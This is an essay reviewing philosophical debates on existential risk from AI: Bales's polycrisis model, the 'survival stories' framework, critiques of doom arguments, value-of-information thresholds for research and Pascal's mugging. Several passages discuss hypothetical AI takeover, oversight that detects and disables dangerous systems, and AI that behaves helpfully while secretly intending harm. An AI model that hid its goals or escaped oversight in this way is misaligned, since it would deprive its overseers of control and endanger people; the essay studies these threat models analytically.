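But engineers normally include the protections when they analyse a failure. In a fault tree, a backup pump appears as one more thing that has to break before the cooling stops. Cyber defence and new regulation play the same role in society, and Bales leaves them out. His account is more like a list of faults in individual parts, made before anyone has checked which parts have a backup.

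Engineers can also run an engine until it breaks, and a spacecraft has a finite number of parts and a mission that ends. Even so, NASA's managers and engineers disagreed by a factor of about 1,000 over the chance of losing a shuttle. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. Nobody will ever have a record like this to settle a disagreement about existential catastrophe.

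Unlike machine parts, societies also react to warnings, so a list of their weak points can go out of date because people have read it. A government that reads about a danger may act to prevent it. Attackers can read the same warnings, though, so the reaction won't always help.

### Asking how humanity survives

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) take the opposite approach in *AI Survival Stories*. They start from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask how humanity might escape. If humanity survives, at least one of the two premises is false. They describe four ways this could happen, which they call "survival stories", and raise a difficulty for each.

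| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Progress has been fast, and a lot of talent and money is going into more |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the dangerous research | The whole world would have to agree, although each country gains by continuing |
| Alignment | The goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity | Scarce resources and human plans to control AI create conflicts |
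| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | The more powerful the AI, the more reliable the safeguards have to be |

Any one of the four survival stories is supposed to be enough. Sceptics can easily dismiss a disaster story as speculative, but if they have to say which survival story they expect, and why, they may find their own view just as speculative. Cappelen and colleagues say explicitly that they want to shift the burden of proof in this way.

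The method is useful against a vague confidence that people will adapt, but changing the question adds no evidence. Someone who asks what will save humanity from AI has already assumed that AI will destroy humanity unless something stops it, and many critics reject that assumption. The burden of proof shifts only to the extent that the arguments for the two premises justify it.

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that an optimist could rule out significant risk only by being unreasonably confident in the survival stories. Whether that is true depends on how closely the stories are connected. Suppose an optimist gives each story a 70% chance of coming true if the ones before it fail. The chance that all four fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. Now suppose that without a technical plateau, each later story has only a 30% chance, perhaps because a race between companies prevents a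 ban and leaves little time for safety work. The chance that all four fail is then 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 10%.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list may be missing some survival stories. For example, many AI systems might exist at once, and the well-behaved ones might restrain the others. If so, the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. Dung suggested combining it with direct estimates of the steps to catastrophe, which may give a lower bound.

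In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they overestimate the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the real reason weren't on it. The comparison seems too generous, because we know from long experience why people miss parties, but we have no experience of civilisations surviving or failing to survive extremely powerful AI.

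### When one survival story is not enough

The method gives an upper bound only if reaching a survival story keeps humanity safe. Vredenburgh argues that it doesn't when the danger accumulates, because AI that has stopped improving could still keep weakening institutions.

Her model for this is a financial crisis, which no single bank sets out to cause. On her account, decades of deregulation led banks to keep less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from others, so its troubles didn't lead to stricter rules. Once reserves fell below a certain point, the system could no longer withstand shocks.

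This affects one of the benefits that Bales leaves out. He allows that accidents might prompt regulation, and Cappelen and colleagues hope that people will use accidents to win support for a ban. But if society absorbs each accident while growing more fragile, no accident may be alarming enough to prompt either response until it is too late. The accident would have to be bad enough to lead to a ban without causing the catastrophe.

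Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model can include slow dangers because it covers thousands of years. If fairly weak AI drove humanity to extinction over several centuries, they wouldn't count that as a technical plateau, because the AI would have proved powerful enough to destroy humanity. They add that they never meant to list every way humanity could fail. A nuclear war between the United States and China over AI, for instance, could happen before anyone built a very powerful system.

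The reply makes the model consistent but less useful. On this definition, people living through a long pause in AI progress couldn't tell whether they had reached a technical plateau, because that would depend on what the existing AI did over the following centuries. Vredenburgh's practical point about plateaus therefore stands.

Vredenburgh also points out that the model leaves out futures in which people survive with very low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues answer that an AI in control of humanity would seemingly have to intend this outcome, and that AI competing with people for resources would have as much reason to push them below subsistence as to push them only down to it. But in the systemic loss of control that Bales describes, many systems pursuing narrow targets could produce such a world without anyone intending it. Whether that future belongs in the model also depends on how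 survival and existential catastrophe are defined. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if AI has political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Bales might count the same world as an existential catastrophe if it permanently closed off a much better future.

### Assumptions that nobody states

Another criticism is that stories about AI catastrophe depend on unstated assumptions. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large academic journal databases and found 233 entries about existential risk from AI. After removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit their criteria, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

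Almost none of the papers discussed the economic, political or material conditions that an out-of-control AI would need, such as investment, chips and data centres. They tended to describe AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. Many also calculated probabilities or dates, which the reviewers think makes speculation look objective. A few papers were exceptions, including one by David Thorstad on the physical and economic limits to growth in AI. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise.

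The review has limits. It mostly reports its findings in words such as "many" and "almost no", so readers can't tell exactly how common each fault is. The reviewers acknowledge that the two databases miss part of the debate and critics of the idea of existential risk seem to publish elsewhere. They searched in September 2024, before Bales finished his paper, and concentrated on AI that escapes human control.

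They do provide a checklist, and Bales does better on it than most of the papers they describe. He discusses who owns advanced AI and how regulation might fail, he states his main assumptions, and his argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious. He does worse on material limits, because he assumes that AI will rapidly become more capable and spread through the economy without asking whether there will be enough chips, electricity and investment. A crash in AI investment could slow that spread before the harms grew large enough to interact.

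Another item on the checklist is whether authors have an interest in drawing attention to AI. Bales discloses that he worked at the Global Priorities Institute, which gets most of its money through Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, and that he owned £634.62 in shares, mostly in technology companies. Readers may want to know about the funding because the institute has some reason to identify new priorities, but it doesn't make any of his three claims less likely to be true.

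Bareis and colleagues want attention to move from hypothetical catastrophes to the harms AI already does. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* argues against separating out "speculative" risks and giving them lower priority. These positions conflict less in Bales's case than in most, because the catastrophe he describes grows out of present harms. For example, research on how job losses affect people's trust in the news would be useful to both camps.

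### Whether such stories can be proved wrong

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts that superintelligent AI will kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. In November 2025 the founders of the AI company Mechanize responded in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) that nothing could refute the book's theory. They argue that a theory about future AI is believable only if it also makes predictions about present AI that researchers can test, and they call a theory that doesn't "functionally unfalsifiable".

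They compare the theory to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Generous behaviour can't rule out a plot, but without specific evidence of one, the idea is implausible. They think the same applies to the idea that helpful AI systems secretly want to kill us.

In a point-by-point comment on the essay, S.K. replies that no existing AI could take over the world or survive without people, so an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying now. A reader discussing Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable, and that experiments in artificial settings are meant to show that such behaviour is plausible, not to prove that it will happen.

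These replies are reasonable, but they leave the theory that AI is dangerous with less support from experience. An observation is evidence only if one theory makes it more probable than its rival does. If dangerous and safe AI would both behave well today, then good behaviour doesn't count for or against the danger. The theory still rests on general principles, and people will differ about how far to trust those.

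Bales is less exposed to this charge, because his harms don't depend on hidden motives and people can observe most of them as they develop. Barnett and colleagues say that the most plausible risks from AI are those with direct precedents in existing systems. But another of their arguments applies with more force to Bales than to Yudkowsky and Soares. People made cars and planes safer by using them and fixing the problems they noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that with superintelligent AI there will be only one chance to get it right. Bales can't say that about a polycrisis that unfolds over decades, which would give people many chances to correct their mistakes. He has to argue that the polycrisis would damage their ability to notice problems and agree on solutions, so his case depends heavily on his claim about society's capacity.

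His method also makes the model harder to refute than it needs to be. He looks only at scenarios in which harms dominate, so a large improvement in cyber defence wouldn't contradict anything he says. He allows for AI making states either weaker or stronger, and if either result supports the model, neither tests it much.

### What would count against a polycrisis

The way to make the model testable is to put the benefits back in and decide in advance which results would count on each side. These are some possibilities:

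| Claim | Evidence against it | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits don't cancel out its harms | Successful cyberattacks and serious accidents become rarer where organisations adopt AI | They become more common, although defenders use AI too |
| INTERACTION | Regions that have suffered one AI harm cope with the next as well as similar regions do | They cope worse, and the gap widens with each new harm |
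| CATASTROPHE | Governments break up AI monopolies, or take decisions back from AI systems that serve people badly | Governments repeatedly try to do this and fail |

No single result would be decisive. Regions that suffer an AI harm may already have been badly governed, so researchers would have to compare them with regions that had similar problems beforehand. If governments broke up one company, that wouldn't prove they could do it again after AI had become much more powerful.

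A few quiet years would also be weak evidence of resilience, because a fragile system can look healthy until it fails. Vredenburgh suggests monitoring and testing resilience directly, as central banks now do when they simulate a sudden shock to see whether banks could withstand it. A government could similarly simulate a cyberattack on hospitals during a disease outbreak and measure how many staff and how much money would be left for anything else.

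Suppose we think society is equally likely to be fragile or resilient. Suppose also that a fragile society has an 80% chance of getting through the next five years without a major AI disaster, and a resilient one has a 95% chance. Five years without one would then lower the probability of fragility only from 50% to about 46%. If a fragile society would pass a good stress test 20% of the time and a resilient one 90% of the time, a pass would lower the probability from 50% to about 18%. Such a test is hard to design because it can include only harms that somebody has already thought of.

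## How plausible a catastrophe must be to justify research

Bales thinks a polycrisis catastrophe is plausible enough to study, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it calls for prevention. These positions are consistent because studying a danger usually costs much less than preventing it. Someone who hears a strange noise from a boiler might pay an engineer £80 to inspect it, even if the boiler is probably fine, but wouldn't pay £3,000 to replace it because of the noise alone. The inspection is worth the money because it might change what they do next. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from learning something before making a decision.

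### The two thresholds

Suppose a catastrophe will happen with probability p unless somebody prevents it, and would cause a loss L. Prevention costs M and averts a share r of the loss. Acting at once therefore saves prL on average, and is worth its cost if:

p > M/(rL)

This is the action threshold. If L is 1,000 units, r is 0.5 and M is 10, it is 10/500, or 2%.

Now suppose that people can first pay K for a study. If the catastrophe is on its way, the study has a chance d of detecting it, and for the moment we can assume that it never raises a false alarm. People who get a warning pay for prevention and gain rL − M. That happens with probability pd, so for people who wouldn't otherwise act, the study is worth its cost if:

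p > K/(d(rL − M))

The research threshold is the lowest probability of catastrophe that justifies a study. If the study costs 0.1 units, has a 20% chance of detecting a real danger, and would yield a net benefit of 490 units by detecting it, the threshold is 0.1/(0.2 × 490), or about 0.1%.

All these numbers are illustrative, as is the 0.8% that came from multiplying the probabilities of the four steps in Bales's argument. That 0.8% falls between the two thresholds. Acting at once would save 4 units on average and cost 10. The study would gain about 0.78 units on average and cost 0.1, a return of nearly eight times its cost, even though it has only a 1 in 625 chance of finding anything.

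Research doesn't always need less evidence than action. In this example, the research threshold is below 2% only if the study costs less than about 2 units. If it costs more, people should either pay for prevention or do nothing, depending on the probability. The study would also be a waste of money if the probability were 5%, because finding nothing would only lower it to about 4%, and prevention would still be worthwhile. The study is useful only if the probability is between about 0.1% and 2.5%.

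The result also depends on the size of the loss. If L were 2,500 instead of 1,000, the action threshold would fall to 0.8% and prevention would be worth its cost too. Many people would put the loss from an existential catastrophe at far more than 100 times the cost of preventing it. Price reasons similarly when he compares AI with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He suggests that figure as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. For the research threshold to be that low, L would have to be about 10 million units. The action threshold would then be 1 in 500,000, and a 0.8% chance of catastrophe would justify immediate prevention. Bales's position is that we should study the danger but haven't yet shown that we should prevent it. That position therefore requires either a fairly high cost of prevention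 or a limit on how much weight a decision can give to enormous losses, and whether there is such a limit is a separate question.

### False alarms and studies that change nothing

Real studies sometimes warn of dangers that don't exist. If a study raises a false alarm with probability f when there is no danger, its expected gain becomes:

pd(rL − M) − (1 − p)fM − K

A false-alarm rate of 1% doubles the research threshold to about 0.2%, because a 1% chance of wasting 10 units on prevention adds an expected cost about equal to that of the study. The table shows how this and some other changes affect the thresholds.

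| Assumptions | Action threshold | Research threshold | Does a probability of 0.8% justify the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 1% false-alarm rate | 2% | 0.2% | Yes |
| Study costs 1 unit instead of 0.1 | 2% | 1% | No |
| Study has a 2% chance of detecting a real danger instead of 20% | 2% | 1% | No |
| Prevention averts 5% of the loss instead of 50% | 20% | 1.3% | No |

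The case for research is therefore less secure than the gap between 0.1% and 0.8% suggests. A study of how AI could bring about a permanent dictatorship might well have a 2% chance or less of detecting the danger in time. The 0.8% estimate is also very uncertain. The range for the same four steps ran from 0.02%, too low to justify even the original study, to 4.7%, high enough to justify acting without it.

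People should accept more false alarms when missing a danger would be much worse than overreacting. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, where doctors treat many patients as possible heart attack cases to avoid missing a real one. Criminal courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. But too many false alarms can make a study worthless. If the false alarm rate were 10%, an alarm would raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.8% to only 1.6%, which is still below the threshold for action. People would be right to ignore the warning, and the money spent on the study would be wasted.

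In this model, a study that couldn't change a decision has no value. Most research on catastrophes will raise or lower the estimated probability somewhat, rather than simply detect a danger or fail to. Suppose one study is equally likely to raise the estimate from 0.8% to 1.2% or lower it to 0.4%. We would know more afterwards, but we wouldn't pay for prevention in either case, so the study has no value. Suppose another study has a 10% chance of raising the estimate to 5% and a 90% chance of lowering it to about 0.3%. If the estimate rises to 5%, prevention would gain 15 units on average, so the study is worth 1.5 units before subtracting its cost.

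A study can also change a decision by making prevention cheaper, even if the probability of the catastrophe stays the same. If researchers found a way to cut the cost of prevention from 10 units to 3, the action threshold would fall to 0.6%, and a catastrophe with a 0.8% probability would be worth preventing. Even a 20% chance of finding such a method would be worth 0.2 units, twice the cost of the study. Bales offers only conjectures about mitigation, and learning which safeguards are cheap may be easier than learning how likely the catastrophe is.

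### Why scientists pursue ideas they don't believe

Philosophers of science have long asked when an idea deserves more work, a quality they call pursuit-worthiness, though usually without any catastrophe in mind. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, traces the modern debate to Larry Laudan, who in 1977 distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, and pursuing it, which means only working on it. Scientists may pursue a theory even though a rival has much better support. Without this distinction, it is hard to see how a new theory could reasonably replace an old one, since every theory starts out with less evidence than its established rivals.

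Peptic ulcers are a favourite example. In 1980 doctors agreed that excess acid, often brought on by stress, caused them. Treatments based on that theory worked reasonably well, and a well-known 1954 study suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robert Warren still investigated whether bacteria were responsible, and their work eventually won a Nobel Prize. *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher, 2022) argues that it was rational for them to investigate the idea even before the evidence supported it. The example is persuasive partly because we know how it ended. Most ideas that go against the evidence are wrong, but people rarely use those as examples.

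Philosophers disagree about what makes an idea worth pursuing. One simple answer is that it needs some evidence, but less than we would need to accept it. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, say that it is often enough for an idea to be minimally plausible, which sounds like Bales's standard. But they add that it can be rational to pursue even an idea that scientists already know to be false, for example because the work would improve a modelling technique. A highly probable idea isn't always worth pursuing either, since there may be nothing more to learn from a well-established theory.

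Laudan's own answer was that scientists may always pursue the theory that is currently solving problems fastest. For example, early nineteenth-century chemists had supported the theory of elective affinities for about a hundred years, and it explained many reactions. John Dalton's atomic theory had serious problems, but it quickly gave chemists new work to do, such as calculating relative atomic weights. Fischer objects that Laudan's rule can't explain why anybody starts work on a new theory, which has no record of solving problems. The polycrisis threat model is also new and has no such record.

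Progress on a theory may also be slow simply because few people are working on it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, point out that general relativity stagnated between about 1925 and 1955, when most physicists were busy with other things, and then revived spectacularly. So a lack of results about how AI harms interact is a weak reason to give up on the subject, though it isn't a reason to start studying it either.

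Many recent accounts focus on how much scientists can expect to learn. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues calculate the value of pursuing an idea from three possible results, in which scientists accept the idea, reject it, or remain undecided:

value of pursuit = V(accept) × P(accept) + V(reject) × P(reject) + V(undecided) × P(undecided) − expected cost

To calculate the expected value of pursuing an idea, scientists multiply each possible result's value for knowledge by its probability and add the products. Suppose a research group thinks it has a 1% chance of accepting the polycrisis model, a 20% chance of rejecting it and a 79% chance of remaining undecided. It values these results at 100, 10 and 1 units. The expected value is 1 + 2 + 0.79 = 3.79 units, so research that costs 2 units is worthwhile. More than half of the expected value comes from the chance of rejecting the model.

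Fleisher's account differs from the decision model mainly in the value it gives to refuting an idea. Fleisher argues that an idea's testability is a good reason to pursue it, although most testable ideas are false, because scientists learn something from a test whatever the result. In the decision model, showing that a danger isn't real is valuable only if it stops people from spending money on prevention or frees them to work on something else.

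Bales appeals to what is at stake, so the decision model suits his argument better. An intellectual interest in how societies fail could justify a philosopher spending a year on the polycrisis model, but it wouldn't justify a government treating the subject as a matter of public safety. The learning model correctly implies, though, that research on the polycrisis wouldn't be a failure if it found that the threat model doesn't work.

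Other accounts rely more on values. Duerr and Fischer judge an idea by its prospects of gaining certain virtues, such as accuracy, simplicity and the power to connect separate phenomena. They don't think anyone can turn these into a score, so competent scientists have to weigh them and may reasonably disagree. The polycrisis model connects phenomena well, since it links unemployment, surveillance and disinformation, but it isn't simple. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) describes four models in particle physics that lack the traditional virtues but are still worth pursuing because they are new and testable. It suggests that there may be no general account of pursuit-worthiness, because so much depends on the state of a field. For dangers, testability seems a more useful guide than the power to connect phenomena, because a model that unifies many harms makes a good story,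 and a good story tends to raise people's estimates of its likelihood whether or not it is true.

Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa, whose account Fischer describes, write in terms of obligations and prohibitions. Scientists who are able to develop a vaccine during a pandemic ought to do so, and nobody should run an experiment that makes animals suffer unnecessarily. Other considerations can override either kind of rule. Such rules allow for a kind of objection that is easy to miss when using the decision model. A study of how AI could help terrorists make a pathogen might have a high value of information and still be wrong to carry out or publish, because terrorists could use it. The model could include that risk, but only if somebody thought of it. Duerr and Fischer object that such rules don't settle what a scientist should do when a project has both good and bad features, as most projects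 do.

Fischer separates the judgement that a question deserves study from an instruction that a particular person should study it. A philosopher can think climate measurements extremely important without having any reason to take them. Bales's conclusion is a judgement that a question deserves study, so a reader could agree with it completely and go on working on malaria.

### Choosing between plausible scenarios

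If a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify research, many scenarios will qualify. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse, and concludes that more research on these connections would be "incredibly valuable". Kasirzadeh makes a similar case for studying accumulating disruptions. Other candidates include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, AI takeover and dangers that nobody has described yet. Each might deserve a study when considered alone, but there aren't enough researchers or money to study them all properly.

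In the nineteenth century, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked on the problem of choosing which hypotheses to test. He complained that proposals for hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while testing even one takes a great deal of time and money. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, describes Peirce's 1879 note on the subject as an economic model of how to select research projects, and thinks a case can be made that it was the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. Peirce also faced the problem in his own work, because he did earth science on a government budget.

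Peirce argues in *§23. Economy of Research*, a short passage from his collected papers, that as information becomes fuller and more precise, its value rises more and more slowly while its cost rises faster and faster. Some questions therefore aren't worth investigating, and the rest are worth investigating only up to a point. His rule is to begin with the study that yields the most value for its cost, continue until its returns fall to those of the next best, then work on both until their returns fall to those of a third, and so on.

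This table applies the decision model to four dangers. The first uses the figures from the polycrisis example, and the other three are imaginary. In each case the loss is 1,000 units, prevention costs 10 and a study costs 0.1.

| Danger | Probability | Chance that the study detects it | Share of loss averted | Expected gain per unit spent on the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Polycrisis example | 0.8% | 20% | 50% | 7.8 |
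| B. Already much studied | 1.5% | 2% | 50% | 1.5 |
| C. Hard to prevent | 1.5% | 20% | 5% | 1.2 |
| D. Less plausible but easy to check | 0.3% | 80% | 50% | 11.8 |

All four dangers justify research, since studying each one gains more than it costs. D ranks first although it is the least plausible, and the two most plausible dangers rank last, because plausibility is only one factor. Tractability, or how much a given effort can achieve, is counted both in the chance that a study will find something and in how much people could do about it. Neglect matters because the first researchers to study a question usually find the easiest answers, which is why B has a low chance of detection.

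Suppose each further study of a danger yields half the gain of the one before. Peirce's rule would then assign three of the first six studies to A, three to D, and none to B or C. The seventh could go to either B or D. A funder who chose dangers by plausibility alone would have started with B and C.

A neglected question may not be worth researching, however, because several experts may have looked at it briefly and seen that it was hopeless. Some parts of a subject can also be neglected while many researchers work on others. Bales calls most paths to catastrophe other than power-seeking AI comparatively neglected in academic work, and that is fair for the polycrisis as a whole. But economists already study automation, and security researchers study cyberattacks. The neglected questions are how the harms affect one another and whether anything could make the damage permanent.

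Peirce would probably have begun with permanence, the last step in the estimate of polycrisis catastrophe, because its probability is uncertain by a factor of 20. In *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude* he recalls a survey by the humorist John Phoenix of the route from San Francisco to the Mission of Dolores. Phoenix measured part of the distance at great expense and with absurd precision, and took the rest from a driver's guess. The precise measurement was pointless while the guess was so uncertain. Better figures for AI-related job losses would likewise do little for the estimate while permanence remains so uncertain.

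Peirce also noticed that it matters how studies are related. If one study could replace another, we should do less of each. Research based on Kasirzadeh's model and research based on Bales's would overlap so much that funders shouldn't budget for them as if they addressed two separate dangers. But if two kinds of information are useful only in combination, it can be worth paying for one that looks unprofitable by itself. For example, neither evidence of interactions between harms nor evidence that damage could become permanent would be enough to justify prevention without the other.

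Nobody can apply such a ranking mechanically to real proposals. Fischer points out that we would need to know every possible result of a project and its probability, and to measure knowledge in the same units as money. The philosopher Jamie Shaw doubts that even experts can do this for research without a deadline. Shaw cites studies in which reviewers' scores had some value for predicting how successful the work would be over the first five years, but not over longer periods. If that is right, funders should distrust fine distinctions between projects on catastrophes decades away. They could still reject projects that would change nothing and spread their money over several of the others.

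Cheaper research won't remove the need to choose which possible catastrophes to study. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues worry about "illusions of pursuitworthiness", which arise when deep learning is so quick and easy to use that scientists overrate the ideas it helps them explore. The decision model gives one reason to share this worry. If AI made a study ten times cheaper, the research threshold would fall from 0.1% to 0.01% with no false alarms, but only from 0.2% to 0.11% with a 1% false-alarm rate, because most of the remaining cost would come from acting on false alarms. Even if AI could produce thousands of cheap reports on possible catastrophes, somebody would still have to work out which ones to believe.

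### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

A study takes up time that the researchers would otherwise have spent on other work. Suppose the polycrisis study displaces work on present harms that would have been worth 0.5 units. The study then has to make up for 0.6 units in total rather than 0.1, so the research threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. A probability of 0.8% still narrowly justifies the study, but it wouldn't if the lost work were worth 0.7 units.

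Critics often say that attention to existential risk takes time and attention away from present problems. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price replies that we can care about both, and that choices about present AI may limit what people can do later. He accepts that time and money are finite, but thinks this is a reason to study present and future risks together.

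Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the critics' claim. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in subject but not in style.

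Participants then rated several possible outcomes. In the first experiment, the researchers asked what AI was capable of causing. They later decided this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions. This table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings of *immediate* harms.

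| Question about immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant would they be? (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. As intended, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

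The second experiment did find a drop of 0.42 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05. A drop would also make psychological sense, since losing a job may seem less important just after reading about the end of humanity. The third experiment found no such drop. It was larger, and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, so it probably deserves more weight. But the combined results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. They show no consistent sign of distraction, but they don't rule it out. Hoes is more careful in a University of Zurich press release, where she says only that talking about long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the LessWrong forum, overstates the findings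 when it concludes from them that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

A bigger limitation is that the experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines. The critics are often concerned about money and political attention, which the experiments didn't measure. People can become more worried about extinction without worrying less about biased software, but a research council can't spend the same million pounds twice, and a minister has limited time for meetings about AI.

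Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that messages about existential risk haven't produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. They also report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction is unlikely to draw much public concern away from present harms, but it is also a poor way to win support for research.

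Much of the research on the polycrisis would also help to reduce present harms, so it mostly needn't compete with work on those harms. The exception is research on the last step to catastrophe. Hardly anyone concerned only with present harms has a reason to ask whether an AI dictatorship could last forever, so only the chance of averting a catastrophe can justify the cost of studying that question.

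## Very small probabilities and the limits of precaution

The research threshold, the lowest probability at which a study is worth its cost, falls as the possible loss grows. In the earlier example, the loss was 1,000 units and the threshold was about 0.1%. If the loss is a billion units, the threshold drops to about 1 in a billion. People who value all of humanity's future could easily choose a figure that large. At that threshold, almost any story about the end of the world would deserve a study, and calling a catastrophe "plausible enough to study" would mean little more than that it is possible.

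### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns this difficulty into a short dialogue, using a name coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magical powers and will keep the promise. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. On average, Pascal would gain 100 happy days for the one he gives up. He always chooses the option with the highest expected value and can't find a mistake in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet.

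Pascal's first reaction is more sensible. He gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying 100 livres, but a much lower chance of repaying 20,000. If the probability always fell faster than the reward grew, bigger promises would never help the mugger. The mugger avoids this problem by getting Pascal to name a probability first and then choosing the reward.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the mugger's magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. Only one vaccine factory can stop it, and the brewery that owns the factory needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill. The descendant gives this story a 1 in a quadrillion chance of being true. But humanity might otherwise have ten quadrillion future members, so buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives on average.

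Bales's argument is very different from the mugger's. The lowest of the illustrative estimates for it was 0.02%, which is two trillion times the probability that Bostrom's Pascal gives to the mugger keeping his promise. Bales also offers evidence for his first two claims, whereas the mugger only raises the reward. The two arguments are more alike for a reader who thinks AI has almost no chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, because the size of the loss is then the only reason left to study the risk.

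### Ignoring what is improbable enough

An obvious defence against muggers is a de minimis threshold, a probability below which people may ignore a danger, however bad. A threshold of 1 in a billion would have saved both the wallet and the £2. It would also fit how people behave. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that most of us calmly accept a 2 in 100 million risk of death, which he compares to an American's yearly risk from sharks.

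The threshold is hard to set. Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped develop the atomic bomb, reportedly said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of destroying all life had been more than 3 in a million. His colleague Hans Bethe suspected that Compton had made the number up. Kent derives a far stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which cap the yearly risk of an event that would typically kill about five people at 1 in a million. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger, so a consistent limit on the risk of killing everyone would be about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. If future generations count too, Kent's rough estimate is 1 in 10²². He doubts that people will ever agree on a single figure.

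Arbitrary limits can still be useful. Towns need a speed limit, even though nothing special happens at 30 miles an hour. But a slightly wrong speed limit does limited harm, while a probability threshold for existential catastrophe might lead people to ignore a danger that deserved enormous effort.

A more serious objection is that anyone can split a large risk into small ones. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million and a polycrisis catastrophe has a probability of 0.8%. An analyst could divide it into 10,000 scenarios, each with its own country, year and first crisis, and each with a probability of 0.8 in a million. Every scenario would then be negligible, although the total risk would be the same. A de minimis threshold therefore needs a rule against artificial divisions, like the one Bales uses for separate harms. But if we group all possible catastrophes together, their total probability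 will always be above the threshold, and we won't be able to ignore any of them.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved that related problems affect rules that give priority to avoiding catastrophe. Such a rule has to overlook some risks, or the tiniest increase in risk would outweigh any benefit. One way is to overlook small differences. Suppose differences below 1 in a million don't count, and compare three policies:

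| Policy | Added risk of catastrophe | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| X | None | None |
| Y | 0.6 in a million | £1 billion |
| Z | 1.2 in a million | £2 billion |

A government would prefer Y to X and Z to Y, because in each case the benefit is larger and the difference in risk is too small to count. But it would prefer X to Z, because the difference in risk between them is large enough to count, so its preferences are circular.

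The other way is to ignore any total risk below a threshold. This avoids the circle, but the government can no longer judge its projects separately. Two factories that each add a risk of 0.6 in a million would each be acceptable alone but unacceptable together. Stefánsson points out that officials would have to assess at once every policy they will ever consider, which nobody can do.

### The case for following expected value anyway

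Expected value avoids both problems. It gives each policy a single number, so preferences can't be circular. It also gives 10,000 small scenarios the same total weight as the one large danger they make up.

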